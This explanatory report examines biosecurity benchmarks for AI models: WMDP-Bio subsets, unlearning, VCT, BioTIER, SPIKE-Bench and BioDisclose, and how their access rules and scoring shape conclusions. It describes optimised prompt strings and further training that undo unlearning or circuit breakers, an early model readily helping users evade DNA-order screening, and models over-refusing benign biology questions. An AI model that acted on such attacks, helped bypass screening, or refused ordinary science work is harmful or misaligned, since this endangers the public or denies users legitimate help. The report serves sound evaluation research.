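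The choice of format matters because a developer who relied on the Robust subset would choose circuit breaking, which further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, and those models largely resisted 10,000 steps of training on the forget corpus, about 300 million tokens. That durability may not carry over to other settings. *DETER* (2026) tests filtering of medical text in models of up to about a billion parameters. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest one matched an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The two results don't directly conflict, because *DETER* used smaller models, a broader subject and a measure of text prediction, but they leave open how much further training it takes to undo filtering.

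Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, similarly found that accuracy depended on the answer format. They took a model that had unlearned the WMDP-Bio material and added an optimised string of characters to each prompt to bring the knowledge back. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they had the model write its answer and checked the text.

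The paper also compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on 100 questions from each part of WMDP. Both slightly reduced an attack's success when the model had to pick a lettered answer. When the model had to write the answer, RMU reduced the attack's success, while NPO tended to increase it. Three of the paper's authors also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the paper is not fully independent confirmation, but it used different models and attacks.

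### What a single figure leaves out

The rankings of ordinary models also differ between the full set and the cloze subset. A 2025 preprint of *Deep Ignorance* tested six open models besides its own on the same subsets, and all six scored 19 to 26 points lower on the cloze subset than on the full set. Gemma-3 4B beat the paper's own unfiltered model by eight points on the full set (61.0% to 52.8%) but scored about the same on the cloze subset (36.2% to 36.3%). Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led Tulu-3 8B by almost three points on the full set but trailed it by more than three on the cloze subset.

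Developers still publish a single overall score. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives CWM a score of 78.1% on all 1,273 questions, compared with 83.2% to 86.4% for three other open models, and concludes that CWM is on par with or below similar systems. Its margins of error, about two points, don't cover the effect of format, which in the preprint was enough to erase an eight-point gap.

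Shortcuts alone can't explain scores this high. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, so even if it got all 405 guessable questions right, it must also have answered about 80% of the Robust subset correctly. By the same calculation, CWM must have answered at least 68% of the subset correctly. Shortcuts matter most for scores between 25% and about 60%, where small, filtered and unlearned models tend to fall. These are also the models whose low scores developers most want to cite as evidence of safety.

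Readers should compare a WMDP-Bio score in that range with 46% as well as 25%, and they need to know whether the model picked a letter or produced the answer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing medical knowledge from training data, reports results for text prediction, multiple choice and free responses side by side. Reflection AI used the standard letter-probability method for WMDP's chemistry questions but warned that score differences reflect performance on a forced-choice test and do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry.

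### When the answer is on the page

Better subsets still measure only what a model has stored, and many models can now look things up. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each from the abstract of one paper in the forget corpus. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, non-experts would find hard, and anyone would find trivial with the abstract at hand. They also told Claude to try not to make the correct answer the longest, a fault they had seen in WMDP-Bio.

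The models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but had not damaged the models' ability to find an answer in a scientific passage.

Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, which fits the idea that circuit breaking disrupts reading. But none of the defences held in the open-book test after the team trained the models further on hazardous text.

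Li and colleagues' case for trusting a low score assumes that the model has to rely on its own knowledge. A closed-book test doesn't measure what a model could find by searching the literature. The filtered models would look safe on the cloze subset, yet they could answer questions on the same topics if given the right text, which for many WMDP-Bio questions is an open-access paper.

The experiment probably overstates what a search tool would add. The team gave each model the right abstract, so it did not have to find the paper, judge whether to trust it or combine it with others. Claude had also written the questions to be trivial to answer with the abstract, so a good open-book score shows little more than competent reading. A real project would involve many questions whose answers are scattered across papers or missing from them.

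O'Brien and colleagues added in the preprint that a person can use a search tool without the model, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift. This argument is good when the hard part is finding one fact, but weaker when the searcher doesn't know which terms to use or can't follow the papers, because a model with good reading comprehension could help with both. The study did not test people, so it can't show how much the model would help them.

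*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for models that act as agents, follows the principle that tests should give models a range of relevant tools, because modern models rarely work by generating text alone. A low score on any WMDP-Bio subset is much weaker evidence of safety if users will connect the model to a search engine.

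## The Virology Capabilities Test, shared only on request

A model connected to a search engine can look up many of the facts that WMDP-Bio covers. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) around problems that a web search does not solve, and it shares the questions only on request. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, which presented the first results in April 2025, explains that the test focuses on troubleshooting because much laboratory work consists of it. A scientist looks at an ambiguous result, often an image, and decides what went wrong and what to try next. Virologists learn this from colleagues and from their own failures and seldom write it down, so exam-style questions about academic facts don't test it.

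### How virologists wrote the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them through the American Society for Virology's annual conference. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six. The 68 experts who contributed wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio also dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

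Each question describes an experiment. In the format SecureBio recommends, it also lists statements about the experiment, and evaluators score answers by exact match. Evaluators can also ask for open-ended answers. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai pointed out that the test is limited to measuring single exchanges. A scientist with a failing experiment would usually ask follow-up questions.

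For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from their stated specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%, and Ho and Berg note that they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already passed the median expert.

Because of the scoring rule, a score of 22% is better than it sounds. Suppose a question has six statements, and a person judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is $q^6$. If SecureBio scored the experts by the exact-match rule, someone who is right about 78% of the statements would score about 22%. A score of 43.8% corresponds to 87% of statements, and 61%, among the best scores at the end of 2026, to 92%. These figures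 are rough because real questions vary in length and a person's errors on one question tend to be correlated. They suggest that the experts knew a good deal, and that the models' lead is smaller when measured statement by statement.

The answer key also affects how to interpret the models' lead over experts. Each key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while models are good at it, probably because they have read the work of so many virologists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. The models may have been right, but only someone with the question and the key can investigate.

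### A test that SecureBio filtered before it locked

SecureBio left out a small portion of virology that it judged excessively hazardous, so even organisations that obtain the test don't see that material. It kept the remaining questions off the public web. SecureBio describes all the techniques in the test as standard methods that researchers use every day, and wrote that the test does not measure hazardousness as such.

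VCT is therefore a proxy benchmark, like WMDP-Bio, but its link to danger is different. The argument for VCT is that a model able to troubleshoot an experiment on a harmless virus could also troubleshoot one on a dangerous virus, because the practical skills are largely the same. Li and colleagues could test their proxy on the 122 WMDP questions they had withheld. SecureBio seems to have excluded topics while planning VCT, before anyone had written questions on them, so there may be no excluded questions to use for the same check.

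Organisations can request the questions from SecureBio for free. Large AI developers also share them with each other. The *Biological weapons development* page on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, quotes Anthropic's description of the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body that also supported the test's development. Recipients can score their own models. Reflection AI compared its model's selections with the correct ones, so it must have had the answer key.

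SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its tests, according to its published principles for model assessment. It also commits to following export-control rules, on the advice of lawyers. Those rules can treat sending technical information to a foreign recipient as an export, so an applicant's country may matter as well as its purpose.

### Why a locked test still needed protection from shortcuts

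A model can still use shortcuts on private questions, because it receives every statement when it takes the test. The exact-match rule protects VCT from blind guessing but makes scores sensitive to small cues. In the six-statement example, a model that classifies 87% of the statements correctly scores about 43%. If wording cues raise its accuracy to 90%, its score rises to 53% without any more knowledge of virology. For example, true statements could tend to be longer and more carefully qualified, as the correct answers in WMDP-Bio are. Pairs of contradictory statements would also help, since at most one of each pair can be true. Only SecureBio and the organisations it has accepted can check VCT for such flaws, as O'Brien and colleagues did for WMDP-Bio.

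SecureBio released the revised version, VCT-v2, on July 24, 2026. The total number of questions fell from 322 to 279, but the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or converted some questions as well as removing others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a summary published on December 2, describes the new version as "more shortcut-resistant" but does not name the shortcuts.

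The same summary lists scores on both versions for GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. With OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, the model scored about 61% on each, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If much of its score on the old questions had come from shortcuts, it should have scored lower on the new ones. The equal scores suggest that this model gained little from shortcuts, unless the revised questions were easier in some other way. A weaker model might lose more because it has less knowledge to draw on.

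Scores on VCT have risen steadily. TakeOverBench lists 19% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% about seven months later. The expert baseline on SecureBio's latest chart is 21.6%, close to the original 22.1%.

Answer keys become less reliable as models surpass the experts who write them. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down from running SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe argued that experts cannot supply the right answers once models outperform the best of them. He proposed tasks that people cannot do but can check, such as predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has yet run. Some of the 39% of VCT that GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong may already be questions where the key's answer is open to dispute.

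### What a recipient can compare

The published VCT-v2 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra (61%) and Beam, Reflection AI's open model (52%), are not directly comparable. SecureBio tested Astra on all 279 questions, while Reflection AI tested Beam on only the 107 without images and warned readers not to treat the result as a score on the complete test.

The smaller set gives a less precise score. By the formula used earlier for WMDP's withheld questions, the 95% margin on a score of 60% is

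$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{107}} \approx 9.3 \text{ points}$$

for the text-only set and about 5.7 points for all 279 questions. A gap of nine points between two models, one from each set, could be chance. These margins describe how well the questions represent practical virology in general, and running the test again doesn't shrink them. In its April 2026 assessment, SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score on the original test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. The margin from the choice of 322 questions is about 5.5 points, so the 0.3 can only describe how much the score varied from run to run.

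GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score also gives almost no information about how the model did on the text-only questions. A score of 61% on 279 questions means about 170 right answers. Since 172 questions have images and 107 are text-only, the model could in principle have earned every point on the image questions, or it could have got all 107 text-only questions right. The true split is surely less extreme, but nobody can work it out from the total.

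The university group can compare models more reliably than a reader of the two reports can. It can download Beam, rerun it on the 107 questions to check Reflection AI's 52%, and then test any other model it can use with the same questions, prompt and scoring rule. A comparison on identical questions is more precise than the separate margins suggest, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. Even then, small gaps mean little. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.2, another open model, led Beam by 4.4 points on the text-only set, which is fewer than five questions.

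Even groups that receive the test cannot make some comparisons. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in versions that the public cannot use, and the released model may block some of the questions. The software around a model can also affect its score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model's VCT score as about 54% "without the Codex harness", the program in which OpenAI's coding agent normally runs. A group that ran the same model inside Codex would not be repeating the same test.

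Studies commonly use only the text-only part of a test. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a study of 27 models, also did this with VCT. This makes the test easier to run on models that cannot read images, but it leaves out most of the questions and much of the skill that SecureBio set out to measure, since reading a result often requires looking at it.

### How refusal-corrected scores mislead

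GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is corrected for refusals, while Beam's 52% counts refusals as wrong answers. SecureBio cautions that its corrected scores do not show how much help users can get with production safeguards on.

The two kinds of score are easy to connect. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and its refusal-corrected score is $c$, its score with refusals counted as wrong is $(1-r)c$. The score it would have earned by answering everything must lie between two limits. At worst it would have failed every question it refused, and at best it would have got them all right:

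$$(1-r)c \;\le\; \text{score if it had answered everything} \;\le\; (1-r)c + r.$$

The interval has width $r$, so the more a model refuses, the less its corrected score reveals. For a refusal-corrected score of 60%, the limits are:

| Share of questions refused | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 62% |
| 16% | 50% | 66% |
| 35% | 39% | 74% |
| 90% | 6% | 96% |

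SecureBio has seen all of these refusal rates in practice. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each refused about 16% of the samples, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. After correction for refusals, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.2%, both ahead of GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. If refusals were counted as wrong, GPT-5.5 would lead with at least 50%, and the other two would score about 47% and 48%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If the version SecureBio used then had about 100 questions, as the July 2026 release does, Opus 4's lead over GPT-5.5 was based on fewer than ten answers per run.

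The answered questions are also not a random sample, because models tend to refuse those that look dangerous. The remaining questions lean towards less dangerous topics, though whether they are also easier depends on the test. The score therefore describes a less hazardous set of questions than the full test, and two models that refuse different questions have in effect taken different tests. SecureBio warns readers about this by drawing models that refused more than a quarter of a test in fainter ink on its charts and adding a warning sign to those that refused more than 90%.

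Refusals are hard to identify. On multi-step tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it would not help and then supplied part of the solution anyway, or offered a safer alternative that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio's correction removes every attempt that contains a refusal statement, even if the rest of it earned points. For those tasks, the corrected score can leave out help that a user would have received.

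A better remedy is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers can make one by removing both the outside filters and the refusals learned in training. SecureBio calls such a version "railfree" and had one for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The chart in its December summary shows four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same underlying model but different safeguards, all scoring between about 59% and 62% on VCT. Refusals therefore probably didn't distort the 61% by much.

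### The companion tests

SecureBio has built three text-only tests alongside VCT. It calls them non-public, but outsiders can get them by arrangement. Mueller and Donoughe reported licensing SecureBio's tests to several leading AI developers, and Reflection AI ran all three.

| Test | What the questions cover | Questions | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work with a few human pathogens that specialists consider most open to misuse | 100 | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
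| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 200 | 33% | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | Research problems that call for very rare specialist knowledge | 96 | 14% | 53.2% | 37.9% |

The question counts are for the releases that Reflection AI used. Its version of HPCT dates from July 2026, after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5, so the two scores in that row may come from slightly different questions. HPCT and MBCT use VCT's format, while WCB requires written answers, which graders check against a list of required points and disallowed errors.

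HPCT comes closest to the material that SecureBio kept out of VCT, because it focuses on the pathogens that worry biosecurity experts most. It also separates the current open models poorly. All 13 that Reflection AI tested scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above the experts. Beam came first with 61% and GLM-5.2 second with 60.7%, a difference of one answer out of 300, since each model answered the 100 questions three times. On MBCT and WCB, where the scores spread out more, Beam ranked eighth.

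The MBCT questions cover techniques that undergraduates learn, so hazard is very unlikely to be why SecureBio keeps them private. More likely reasons are that they could leak into training data and that SecureBio licenses its tests. SecureBio places tighter restrictions on ABLE, a test of whether AI agents can use specialised biological design tools to make a pathogen more dangerous. It keeps ABLE for its own independent assessments instead of licensing it openly.

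GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on HPCT but did worse than earlier models on MBCT and WCB. SecureBio interpreted these results as continued strong performance without a step change. Together, the four tests support a more cautious assessment than VCT alone, on which the model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model.

### What the dashboard and the assessments let a reader check

People without access to the questions can still use SecureBio's public dashboard. According to SecureBio, it covers more than a dozen measures and models from nine companies, going back more than three years. It also has a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the scores using the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Readers can check whether a developer's score is close to SecureBio's for the same model, and whether one model still outscores another when the same people test both.

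A mismatch between two scores is a reason to ask how the tests were set up, but doesn't by itself show that either score is wrong. Even SecureBio's own figures can differ for the same product name. In its April 2026 assessment, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on WCB. Two months later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%. The released model may have been better than the early version, or SecureBio may have run it in a different program. Since October 2026, the dashboard has also tracked how models respond to SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, because the same model can answer the same prompts differently on different days, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

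SecureBio's pre-release assessments go further because SecureBio, like some other independent evaluators, can test versions of a model that the public cannot use. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One finding concerned requests for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's outside filters switched off, the early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, but if a user had got past the filters, the early model would have refused almost none of them. Neither VCT scores nor the scores OpenAI published would have revealed this.

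Readers have to take the rest on trust, including the quality of the questions, the accuracy of the answer keys and the decisions about which material was too hazardous. SecureBio has checks against leaks, but outsiders can't repeat them. It regularly compares models' scores on held-out questions with their scores on the others. It also marks its tests with canary strings, unique sequences of characters that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so that the developer cannot train its model to do better on particular questions.

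SecureBio's published principles give some grounds for that trust. It accepts no funding that depends on its results, discloses the funding it does accept, and promises to correct errors in public. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. Many of these rules follow a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes SecureBio. SecureBio helped write the standard and reviews its own assessments against it, which gives weaker assurance than an outside review. The developers whose models it judges also pay to license its tests.

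## BioTIER, where the questions themselves are sensitive

BioTIER, which SecureBio announced in July 2026, measures whether a model answers a request, while the organisation's knowledge tests measure whether a model can answer correctly. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present it as a refusal benchmark, a set of requests that experts have sorted in advance into those a model should decline and those it should answer. It needs no answer key or expert baseline, because a grader only has to check whether the model supplied what the user asked for.

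A refusal benchmark has no answer key, but its questions can still be dangerous to publish. In a knowledge test such as WMDP-Bio, most of the danger is in the answers. A question reveals that some technique exists, but an attacker needs the right option to learn much from it. For a refusal benchmark, a virologist has to write requests that no model should fulfil, which means imagining what a capable attacker would want to know. A novice who reads those requests learns what to ask. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom called this an attention hazard, meaning that pointing to a dangerous idea can raise the risk even when the idea is no secret. A few hundred such requests, sorted by severity, would show which routes to harm specialists fear most.

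Anyone with the list of requests could also get responses to nearly all of them. Of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, the most permissive answered 379 of the 398 requests it should have refused, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. The researchers did not check whether the responses were correct.

### Who wrote the prompts and what they cover

Fifteen specialists in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields, all with PhDs, wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the team kept only those the reviewers agreed on. The team then used a language model to look for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them.

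| Risk set | Prompts | What the prompts are about | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the greatest potential for mass harm | Refuse all general users |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research knowledge with both medical and harmful uses | Answer verified scientists only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Always answer |

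The highest-risk and dual-use prompts form BioTIER-refuse, and the benign ones form BioTIER-permit, which tests whether models refuse too much. Ten of the 24 benign themes, such as how vaccines work or how epidemics spread, are deliberately close to the boundary between the two sets. A model that refused every prompt that named a virus would do well on BioTIER-refuse but badly on these themes.

Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get answers to the dual-use prompts. But the benchmark tests how models treat general users, so every answer to a dual-use prompt lowers the score. A model that refused all the highest-risk prompts and answered all the dual-use ones would score 249 out of 398, or about 63%. A model that refused 63% of each kind would get about the same score but be far more dangerous.

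The labels are also open to dispute. The dual-use set includes requests for help with laboratory safety paperwork, which is routine work for many biologists. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts judge risk thresholds subjectively and that doubtful cases may remain. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, argue that no benchmark can prescribe one correct pattern of refusals. Their test gives AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard, and checks whether the agents notice the hazard without refusing legitimate work.

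### How the responses are graded

Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of the 52 models, from ten developers. If the developer's filter blocked a request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained the specific information the user had asked for. An answer surrounded by warnings still counted as an answer, but a response that gave general background instead of the requested detail counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the responses they judged.

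This grading ignores accuracy. A model that invents a plausible method gets the same mark as one that gives a working method, so Marshall and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on the information a user could obtain. They leave uplift to studies with human participants.

Running BioTIER also creates a new hazard, a large file of answers to dangerous requests. Ten attempts at each of 398 prompts on 52 models produce about 207,000 responses, and the permissive models gave substantive answers to most of the prompts. Some of those answers are probably wrong, but the correct ones would be more useful to an attacker than the prompts.

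### What SecureBio released, and to whom

The full set of BioTIER prompts is not public, although Marshall and colleagues write in their abstract that they release the benchmark. In their introduction, they write more narrowly that it will be available to AI developers for testing models before release. A note at the end of the paper offers the data, on reasonable request, to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, and gives an email address for people who want BioTIER for legitimate model evaluation. SecureBio's launch post, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, describes access most clearly, offering the benchmark to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers through a "gated request process".

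BioTIER is therefore a gated benchmark, and the documents differ on who can get access. A microbiologist who thinks the labels are too strict might count as a biosecurity researcher but is unlikely to work for an organisation known for AI safety. Neither the paper nor the launch post explains how SecureBio verifies applicants.

The gate also covers the 144 benign prompts, which Marshall and colleagues believe every model should answer, so information hazard can't be the reason for restricting them. Marshall and colleagues also worry that developers with access could train on the benchmark, and they keep a held-out set to detect this.

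Instead of the full set of prompts, the team published a description of every theme, nine sample prompts, and the test dates and scores of all 52 models. A public tracker on SecureBio's website shows the scores for both halves of the benchmark.

### What a critic can test

The published scores vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the BioTIER-refuse prompts, while the most permissive model refused 5.6%. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) refused 47.1%. On BioTIER-permit, most models answered more than 98% of the prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. Critics can use these figures to compare models tested in the same way, and the theme descriptions to argue that a subject belongs in a different set.

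Readers cannot examine the paper's most striking result because Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of the topic involved, one of the highest-risk themes, which they label CA-1. The topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the failures of the four models that refused most reliably, all made by Anthropic. Of the 52 models, 36 answered every prompt on the topic, and even the strictest model answered half. Naming it would show an attacker where almost every developer's safeguards fail.

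Developers may have overlooked CA-1, or they may have considered the topic and decided it was safe to discuss, in which case the result shows a disagreement with SecureBio's reviewers. The second explanation is plausible for Anthropic, whose models refuse nearly everything else in the set. Only someone who knows the topic can judge which is right.

By the team's own ratings, the benign prompts are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the ones that models should refuse. A model could therefore appear to recognise danger when it is reacting to long, practical requests. Marshall and colleagues varied the prompts' tone and directness so that models could not rely on alarming words, and they wrote some detailed, practical requests for the benign set. Critics would need the prompts to measure how much the remaining difference matters.

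*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem with a different design. Its 141 prompts, built from public databases, are in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use, so a model that treats the three prompts differently is probably responding to the risk. Weidener and colleagues also argue that ranking models by refusal rate alone puts them in the wrong order.

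Anyone can test for excessive refusals with harmless prompts. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's personal site, describes Anthropic's Claude Opus refusing test prompts about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. The researcher and a colleague then asked several models about a laboratory method for removing human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The comparison cost $4.59. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the tracker, on which Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the benign prompts in late October.

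Checking for too few refusals is much harder for an outsider, because they would have to write dangerous requests and so produce a small version of the list that SecureBio keeps private.

### Scores that changed within weeks

On July 2, 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using the same prompts and grading, five to eight weeks after the first run.

| Model | BioTIER-refuse, May | BioTIER-refuse, July 2 | Change in points |
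|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | About 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |

GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points in May but trailed it by 21 in July. Gemini's improvement seems to have come from Google's filters, which produced nearly all of its refusals in July. In May, the model itself had written all of them. The four models' scores on the benign prompts moved by about two points at most, so Gemini's stricter filter had little effect on legitimate users by this measure.

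These changes also make the ranking of the 52 models less reliable, because the first runs were spread over eleven weeks. A ten-point gap between two developers may reflect the test dates as much as the companies' policies. SecureBio named GPT-5.5 Pro in its launch post as one of the models whose scores had fallen, but the paper lists a second run only for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

The regular runs that SecureBio began in October 2026 have found further changes. Between October 29 and November 5, the share of benign prompts that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's score on BioTIER-refuse fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Most other models held steady. SecureBio traced both changes to the developers' filters. Anthropic's model card of November 9 supports this for Opus 5.5, stating that the company had continued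 to reduce false alarms from its safety classifiers. Model cards describe safeguards at or just before launch, so the launch figures would not have shown either change.

Researchers who obtain a gated test can rerun it at any time on a downloadable model such as Beam, but they can't restore earlier filters on a model that runs on a company's servers. Suppose SecureBio gives a researcher access to its test, and the researcher measures 74% for a hosted model that SecureBio had reported at 46%. The researcher can't tell from the two scores whether SecureBio made a mistake or the developer changed the safeguards.

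The evidence lacks a second measurement from the same day, which only people who already have the prompts can make. SecureBio has them, decides who else gets them, and chooses which models to run and how often. The measurements also depend on the graders, which are commercial models that their developers could change or withdraw. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues report that the funders had no role in writing the prompts or analysing the results.

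Two groups could reduce the dependence by running the prompts on the same days. SecureBio could also publish the benign half, though developers might train on it. If that half had been public, outsiders could have confirmed the jump in Opus 5.5's score, which came entirely from harmless questions.

### SPIKE-Bench and BioDisclose

Two other teams published tests of dangerous biology in 2026 and divided the public and restricted parts differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPIKE-Bench, which has 631 prompts asking a model to design a toxin-like protein. Software checks whether the model complied, whether its sequence resembles a natural protein, and whether a classifier predicts that the protein is toxic. The main score is the share of prompts whose output passes every check.

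Most of the hazard in this test is in the answers. The prompts describe properties of natural toxins already in a public database, but a model's output could be a new candidate toxin. Quan and colleagues therefore published none of the generated sequences that passed. They also did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, to avoid creating a verified harmful one, so the score is only a computer prediction of harm.

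The scoring software is sensitive too, because someone could use its results to pick out the most promising candidates. Quan and colleagues made the code public anyway, but they built it from existing public prediction tools and chose not to develop a stronger one. They review each request for the prompts, and recipients must agree not to pass them on or use them to make biological agents. The gated collection also includes the benign prompts used to test for excessive refusals, as BioTIER's does.

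In these results, a model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how dangerous its outputs were. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet 24.1% and 24.4% of their outputs passed every check. Some models that refused nothing scored close to zero because they could not write a plausible protein. Very high refusal rates did predict low scores, since the five models that refused more than 90% of the requests all scored 1.1% or less. BioTIER has no equivalent check on the content of answers, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in the information they reveal.

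*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) is a benchmark of 480 prompts, made by writing each of 24 scenarios in 20 ways. The public version replaces organisms, materials and quantities with placeholders, but keeps each record's identifier, the name of the model tested and the grade its response received. The grades range from refusal, through general concepts and specific details, to a complete procedure. Researchers who need the full text have to state their purpose, their affiliation and how they will protect the data, and they may receive only the part they need.

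Zhu and colleagues set release rules for responses separately from prompts, based on how hazardous each response is. Refusals and conceptual answers can generally be public after routine screening, detailed answers may need redaction, and complete procedures stay out of the open release. BioTIER's binary grading could not support this policy because it puts a vague partial answer and a full set of instructions in the same category.

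Anyone with the labels and identifiers can check the statistics without reading the dangerous prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave detailed or complete answers to 36.7% of the prompts. If all 480 prompts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But 20 versions of one scenario tend to produce similar responses, so the effective sample size is closer to 24. Zhu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios and got a range of 24.8% to 49.0%.

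Redaction prevents outsiders from checking the grades, because they can't judge whether a response contained useful details when they see only placeholders. Two people graded 250 of the responses by hand, and the automatic grader matched their final labels 91.2% of the time, but outsiders have to trust those labels too.

BioDisclose and BioTIER rank at least one pair of models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused fewer of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than Qwen3.7 Max did, but it gave fewer detailed answers on BioDisclose, 49.2% compared with 64.0%. The benchmarks differ in topics, wording, grading and dates, and finding out which difference explains the reversal would require access to both sets of prompts.

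The test conditions may be the hardest part to reproduce, because the models and filters may have changed since. Zhu and colleagues logged the exact model identifiers, settings and time of each test, which would help a later team tell whether a different result came from a changed model or a mistake, but the access policy also covers the release of those logs.

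## Restricting access against training-data leaks, and how that reason is confused with hazard

BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts, which SecureBio thinks every model should answer, are restricted along with the dangerous ones. Makers of ordinary science tests also restrict harmless questions, to keep them out of training data.

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, reports that skilled non-experts got 34% right, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. Developers often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions on which random guessing scores 25%.

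GPQA's makers distribute the questions in a password-protected file and publish the password, so anyone can read them. The password keeps out web crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk and supply much of the text that models train on. The makers also attach a canary string, which helps developers find the data and exclude it. Without such measures, GPQA could lose its main strength, which is that its questions are hard to answer even with half an hour of searching. As *BenchMarker* points out, once someone posts a question with its answer, a model with a search tool can find the page and repeat the answer, even if it never trained on that page.

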